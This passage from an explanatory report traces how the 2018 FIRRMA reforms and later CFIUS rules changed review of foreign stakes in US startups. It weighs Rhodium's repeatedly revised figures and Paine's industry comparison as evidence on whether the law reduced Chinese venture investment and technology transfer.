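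The Treasury then drafted permanent rules. Axios' *Venture capital industry wants more clarity on foreign investment rules* reports that the venture association sent objections in 11 areas in October 2019. The association asked how CFIUS would classify an American firm with offices and partners abroad, and whether routine reports to a startup's board would count as technical information. It argued that unclear rules would lead cautious investors to file unnecessarily and slow the committee down for everyone.

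The final rules took effect on 13 February 2020. They extended reviews of minority stakes to infrastructure and personal data, and exempted some investors from Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. The Treasury resolved the question about overseas offices based on where the general partner primarily directs the fund. It also shortened the notice period for mandatory declarations to 30 days and temporarily kept the list of 27 industries.

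On 15 October 2020 the Treasury replaced that list with a test based on export licences. The parties must file if the company would need US government permission to export its critical technology to the investor's country, or to the country of certain owners of the investor. This applies even if the investor doesn't plan to export anything. The change made nationality much more important, because many items that can go to Germany or Japan without a licence need one for China.

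### One investment under four sets of rules

Suppose a private venture fund in Shanghai buys 4% of a California startup that designs AI chips. The fund gets an observer seat on the board but no vote and no veto. Assume also that the chip design is on the export control list and would need a licence for China. The outcome depends on when the parties sign and close the deal:

| Date of the deal | Can CFIUS review it? | Must the parties file? |
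|---|---|---|
| Before 10 November 2018 | No: the fund has no control | No |
| 10 November 2018 to 12 February 2020 | Yes: the observer seat is enough | Yes, 45 days before closing: semiconductors are on the industry list |
| 13 February to 14 October 2020 | Yes, for the same reason | Yes, 30 days before closing, under the same list |
| From 15 October 2020 | Yes, for the same reason | Yes, 30 days before closing: the design needs a licence for China |

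CFIUS might clear the investment after reviewing it, perhaps on condition that the observer leaves the room when the board discusses chip design. But a startup that needs money within three weeks may turn the investment down simply because the review takes too long.

Small changes to the facts produce different results. If the fund gives up the observer seat and receives only financial reports, the committee cannot review its 4% stake at any date in the table. If the chip is too ordinary for export controls, it is not a critical technology, and the observer seat matters only if the startup also handles sensitive data or infrastructure. If the fund is German rather than from Shanghai, the parties must still file in 2019. After October 2020, they don't have to file if the design can go to Germany without a licence, although CFIUS may still review the deal.

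The Shanghai investors could also put the same money into an American venture fund as limited partners and let its general partner buy the 4%. If they stay within the exception, CFIUS cannot review their part in the deal as a covered investment. In July 2020 Haynes Boone advised American funds to consider raising money this way in China and Hong Kong, from investors who could no longer buy into sensitive startups directly. Rhodium's totals would not include this money.

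## Did the reforms drive Chinese venture investors away?

Chinese venture investment in the United States fell in 2019, the first full year in which CFIUS could review small stakes, and partly recovered in 2020. FIRRMA probably caused some of the fall, especially in industries where investors had to file with CFIUS. The size of its effect is uncertain because China's technology sector slumped in the same months and Rhodium kept revising its figures for the years before and after the law.

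### Rhodium's assessments from 2019 to 2021

In May 2019 Hanemann and colleagues called the law's overall effect on Chinese venture investors "modest". It was too early to expect much more, because the pilot programme had covered only the last seven weeks of 2018, a record year, and the researchers had just one further quarter of data. Stephen Heifetz, a lawyer and former CFIUS member, told Reuters that a modest effect was unsurprising while nobody knew how the government would interpret and enforce the rules (Somerville, 2019, *Chinese investment in U.S. startups peaks but 'tremendous uncertainty' ahead*).

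The mix of deals had changed more than the total. Citing Rhodium, Somerville reported that state-owned investors made about five deals a month in mid-2018 and almost none by February 2019. Chinese investors in general were also avoiding startups whose deals would require a filing. Somerville named artificial intelligence, data analytics and cybersecurity as fields they avoided.

Rhodium's technology tags don't clearly confirm that retreat. Hanemann and colleagues found that between 2014–2015 and 2018–2019, AI's share of Chinese-backed rounds rose, big data's rose slightly, and cybersecurity's fell by 2 percentage points. But the later period includes ten months before the pilot programme began and fourteen months after, so the average could hide a sharp change in late 2018.

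*Sidelined*, the half-year update of July 2019, reported 14% fewer rounds with Chinese investors in the first half of 2019 than in the previous six months. Hanemann and colleagues counted fewer than ten deals by state-owned investors, compared with the usual 15 to 25 per half-year. The drop is large but less extreme than the monthly figures suggest, because they start from an unusually busy period. The mid-2018 rate of five deals a month would make 30 in half a year. The researchers attributed the drop "at least partially" to the US law, as Chinese state firms were also cutting their investments worldwide.

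Rhodium's *Disruption*, released in January 2020, put Chinese venture investment in the US at $2 billion for 2019, according to InnovationAus' *US-China trade stoush hurts Aussie tech*. In its account of the launch event, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2020) wrote that market forces appeared to be the main reason venture flows between the two countries had fallen, with politics and regulation adding to their effect.

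That judgement covered investment in both directions. In Rhodium's May 2020 figures, US investment in Chinese startups fell by $14.6 billion in 2019, while Chinese investment in US startups fell by $2.1 billion. The main cause of the combined decline may therefore not have been what mainly reduced Chinese investment.

That May, Hanemann and colleagues wrote about the Chinese part alone and gave policy more weight. They attributed some of the fall to turbulence in China's technology market, which had made it harder for some Chinese venture investors to raise money, but they also described political tensions and new rules such as FIRRMA as important factors. The decline extended across funding stages, industries and types of investor, which they took as a sign of tighter screening and worsening sentiment.

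In May 2021 Hanemann and colleagues estimated that Chinese investment in US startups had then risen to $3.2 billion in 2020. American investors put $2.5 billion into Chinese startups that year, so the Chinese total was larger for the first time. Preliminary data for the first quarter of 2021 showed another $1.3 billion of Chinese investment across 92 rounds.

### How large was the fall?

The answer depends on which edition of Rhodium's figures one uses:

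| Published | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | $3.6 billion, more than 270 rounds | – | – |
| January 2020 | – | about $2 billion | – |
| May 2020 | $4.7 billion | $2.6 billion, 261 rounds | – |
| May 2021 | $4.7 billion | $2.3 billion, 305 rounds | $3.2 billion, 249 rounds |

Chinese venture investment fell 28% in 2019, from $3.6 billion to $2.6 billion, according to the first annual-report estimate for each year, but 51% according to the 2021 edition. The later figures are probably better because they draw on more complete records. Rhodium's early assessments were provisional, and when it called the law's effect modest, it was using a 2018 total that it later raised by $1.1 billion.

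The number of funding rounds with Chinese investors barely fell. Rhodium first counted a little over 270 for 2018 and 261 for 2019, and later raised the 2019 count to 305. But it attributed much less money per round to Chinese investors in 2019 than in 2018.

Some of that difference could come from missing information, since rounds of undisclosed size count as zero dollars. Between the 2020 and 2021 editions, Rhodium added 44 rounds for 2019 but cut that year's total value by $300 million. If startups with Chinese investors disclosed round sizes less often after FIRRMA, the dollar total would exaggerate the decline in Chinese investment. If they stopped naming those investors, the number of rounds would also understate Chinese activity.

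Quarterly estimates changed even more. InnovationAus cites a *Disruption* estimate of $1.7 billion for the first quarter of 2018, but four months later Rhodium estimated $1 billion for the same quarter.

In the 2021 edition, Hanemann and colleagues also wrote that Chinese-backed rounds across Rhodium's technology areas fell by 60% between 2017–2018 and 2019–2020. The number of deals cannot have fallen that much. Rhodium recorded 554 rounds in 2019 and 2020, so a 60% drop would require almost 1,400 in 2017 and 2018, but in 2019 it had counted only about 1,700 from 2000 to 2018. The researchers may have added up technology tags instead of rounds, and may have tagged the newer deals less completely.

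Several large, late-stage rounds produced the 2020 rebound, while the number of rounds fell by 56. One of the largest deals on Rhodium's list raised nearly $500 million for the health company Lyell, and Rhodium names Sequoia Capital China as the Chinese investor. Under the ownership rule Rhodium described in 2019, that firm counted as American. Either another Chinese investor joined the round or Rhodium had reclassified the firm, and reclassification could account for part of the $0.9 billion increase.

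### Rival explanations

Chinese capital controls are a poor explanation for the 2019 fall in Chinese venture investment in the US. Beijing tightened the controls after 2016, yet investment climbed to its peak in 2018. It rose again in 2020, when Beijing was still refusing to loosen them. The controls may still have reduced the total amount invested.

The slump in China's technology sector fits the dates much better. Hanemann and colleagues cite Pitchbook data showing that Chinese startups raised $61 billion in the first half of 2018, $37 billion in the second half and $17 billion in the first half of 2019. Venture firms that struggled to raise money at home had less to invest in foreign startups of any kind. But the slump continued in 2020, when Chinese investment in the US went up. Hanemann and colleagues count barely 8,000 funding rounds for Chinese technology companies in 2019 and 4,000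 in 2020.

The trade war could also have discouraged investors in every industry. Trade talks broke down in May 2019, and the Trump administration restricted American sales to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Annual totals do not show the effect of these events separately from that of FIRRMA.

The pandemic came too late to explain the decline in 2019. Chinese investors put an estimated $400 million into US startups in the first quarter of 2020, down from $640 million a year earlier. Later that year, the pandemic may have helped direct money towards health companies, which accounted for 132 of the 249 rounds.

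Overall venture funding in the US and investment by other foreigners both stayed close to their 2018 peaks in the first half of 2019, so a weak American market did not cause the drop either. Rhodium called it "distinctively Chinese". A drop limited to one country's investors is often good evidence of a policy effect, but FIRRMA's pilot programme also applied to Canadian and German investors. The law can still explain the drop if Chinese investors expected CFIUS to refuse them while others expected only paperwork and delay, but trouble inside China would produce the same pattern.

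The near-disappearance of state-owned investors is better evidence that the law had an effect. Lawyers told Reuters that they would probably be unable to win approval for a stake in a startup with sensitive technology. Private Chinese investors had a better chance of approval and kept investing. But Chinese state firms were also retreating worldwide, which accounts for an unknown part of the drop.

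Stricter enforcement under CFIUS's older powers may also have driven investors away. In the first half of 2019, the committee made Beijing Kunlun, a Chinese technology company, sell the dating app Grindr, and made iCarbonX sell PatientsLikeMe, a health research service. Both buyers had closed their deals without voluntarily submitting them for review, and Hanemann and colleagues note that neither order relied on FIRRMA's new powers. The orders could have frightened venture investors even without FIRRMA. Kunlun itself, however, joined a funding round for the self-driving car company Pony.ai in early 2020.

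If the filing requirement had caused most of the decline, investment should have fallen most in sensitive industries. Rhodium's broad categories don't show this pattern. Rounds in information and communications technology fell by 6% in the first half of 2019, compared with 15–30% in most of the other leading sectors. In 2020, consumer products dropped from 22 rounds to 7 while health grew, even though biotechnology research was on the pilot programme's list. This comparison is crude because Rhodium's 14 industries don't match the 27 on the government's list. For example, a health startup might do biotechnology research or sell scheduling software.

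### Comparing affected and unaffected industries

A before-and-after comparison cannot show what Chinese investors would have done in 2019 without FIRRMA. The finance researcher Fiona Paine tried to estimate this in a 2025 working paper, *Not on Terra Firma*, by comparing US industries affected by the law with unaffected ones. *Should Governments Restrict Foreign Investments in Startups?* (Paine, Townsend and Xu, 2025) summarises her results.

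Suppose, in an invented example, that Chinese investors backed 100 startups in each group of industries before the law. Afterwards they back 50 in the affected group and 82 in the other. The slump in China presumably hit both groups, so the unaffected industries indicate what would have happened anyway:

50 ÷ 82 = 0.61, or 39% fewer than expected.

Paine's estimate for Chinese venture firms is also about 39%. This is the strongest evidence that FIRRMA itself reduced Chinese investment, because a general shortage of Chinese money alone would not create such a gap between industries.

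The method could still overstate FIRRMA's effect in two ways. First, investors who avoided the affected industries may have moved into the others, which would widen the gap. If ten of the 82 startups in the example were funded only because of this shift, the true loss would be 1 − 50/72, or 31%. Second, Congress also overhauled export controls in 2018, and those rules concentrate on sensitive technology too, so an industry comparison could attribute some of their effect to FIRRMA.

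Paine also found that the total number of startups receiving venture funding fell by 10% in the affected industries. This is more surprising, because Chinese investors had joined only about 10% of the rounds there. Even if every round lost its funding when a Chinese investor withdrew, the direct loss would be roughly

10% × 39% = 4% of rounds.

The other 6 percentage points must come from other investors, or from something else that happened in those industries. Paine attributes them to American venture firms losing Chinese partners. Firms that had invested alongside Chinese ones cut their funding of US startups by about 29% relative to their investments abroad, and those with the closest Chinese ties cut the most. Investment abroad is an unstable benchmark because US investment in China was also collapsing, but the link between the cuts and earlier partnerships supports her explanation.

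During the debate over the bill, MacroPolo predicted that Silicon Valley could easily replace Chinese cash but would miss Chinese investors' connections. Paine's results contradict the first claim, because startups that had already taken Chinese money found it harder to raise their next round after FIRRMA, especially if a long time had passed since the last one. Paine also found that American biotechnology startups with Chinese investors had been 22% more likely than others to register drug trials in China, which supports the second claim.

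Biotechnology startups with earlier Chinese backing also became more likely to suspend drug projects or license them to other companies. The effect was strongest where the Chinese investor had led the funding round, and it was larger for riskier drugs and for startups that had never had a drug approved. The average innovativeness of newly funded startups in the affected industries also declined. The loss of Chinese-backed companies does not explain this decline, because they had been about as innovative as the rest.

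Paine and colleagues report these effects without margins of error, and Paine is summarising her own work, so other researchers need to confirm the size of the harm to American startups. The findings are compatible with the growth of health deals in Rhodium's data, since Chinese investment in an affected industry can grow and still be lower than it would have been without the law.

### Did the investments transfer technology?

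The reforms' costs are easier to measure than their security benefits. *Fencing Off Silicon Valley* (Akcigit, Ates and colleagues, 2020) examines foreign companies' investments in US startups from 1976 to 2015. Its data end before FIRRMA, so it cannot measure the law's effects, but it is relevant to the risk the law was meant to reduce.

After a foreign company invested in a US startup, patenting in the startup's field rose in the investor's home country. The investor also became more likely to cite the startup's patents. These effects were largest when the investor's country lagged in the technology, and were two to three times the average when the investor was Chinese.

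This partly answers the 2018 complaint that nobody had shown venture investment transferring technology. The evidence applies most clearly to corporate investors, who can use what they learn in their own products. Akcigit, Ates and colleagues point out in a later Federal Reserve note, *Cross-border venture capital and reverse technology flows* (2024), that much of the American concern centred on such companies. In Rhodium's data, companies and their venture arms joined fewer than half of the Chinese-backed rounds in 2018.

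Paine and colleagues retell a case from Akcigit and colleagues, that of Kateeva, a California maker of display equipment. Scientists trained at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded it in 2008 and developed a printer for making advanced screens. American venture firms paid for the early work but were reluctant to finance expensive manufacturing. In 2016 Kateeva raised $88 million in a round led by Chinese investors, including the display makers BOE and TCL. By 2019 it was short of money and borrowed from a Chinese finance group on terms that strengthened its Chinese investors' control. Senior engineers left, and manufacturing and intellectual property appeared to move to China. The case supports both sides of the debate, because the Chinese money also kept an American company going when domestic investors would not.

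Paine found a smaller sign of the same process in biotechnology. Before FIRRMA, US and Chinese startups that shared a Chinese investor and worked on similar treatments tended to advance together. After the law passed, this pattern weakened and the Chinese startups fell further behind. The law may have slowed the spread of knowledge, but this doesn't show that the knowledge mattered for national security.

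Whether the trade-off was worthwhile depends on the security cost of foreign investment, which nobody can observe. Akcigit and colleagues built a model in which a government weighs startups' need for foreign capital against the knowledge that foreign investors take home. Raising barriers to foreign corporate investors could be the best policy if the security cost equals 2.3% of GDP, a figure based on past US spending on nuclear deterrence. If the cost is more modest, the best policy in the model is to lower them.

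### Screening in both directions

Policy has continued to tighten. In February 2025 the Trump administration announced its America First Investment Policy. According to Paine and colleagues, it extends scrutiny to more "strategic" industries and adds compliance requirements for venture firms that have both foreign investments and foreign limited partners. This is a significant change because FIRRMA had largely spared limited partners.

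The US government has also begun to screen American investment in China, to keep it from helping China develop sensitive technologies. President Biden signed an executive order in August 2023, and the resulting rules took effect in January 2025. They require American investors to report some investments in Chinese semiconductor, quantum technology and AI companies, and prohibit others. The Treasury proposed a further rule in October 2026.

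American venture investors had pulled back long before those rules, though their investment in Chinese startups recovered to nearly $2 billion in the first quarter of 2021. Paine and colleagues warn that investors may route money through third countries unless allies adopt similar restrictions.
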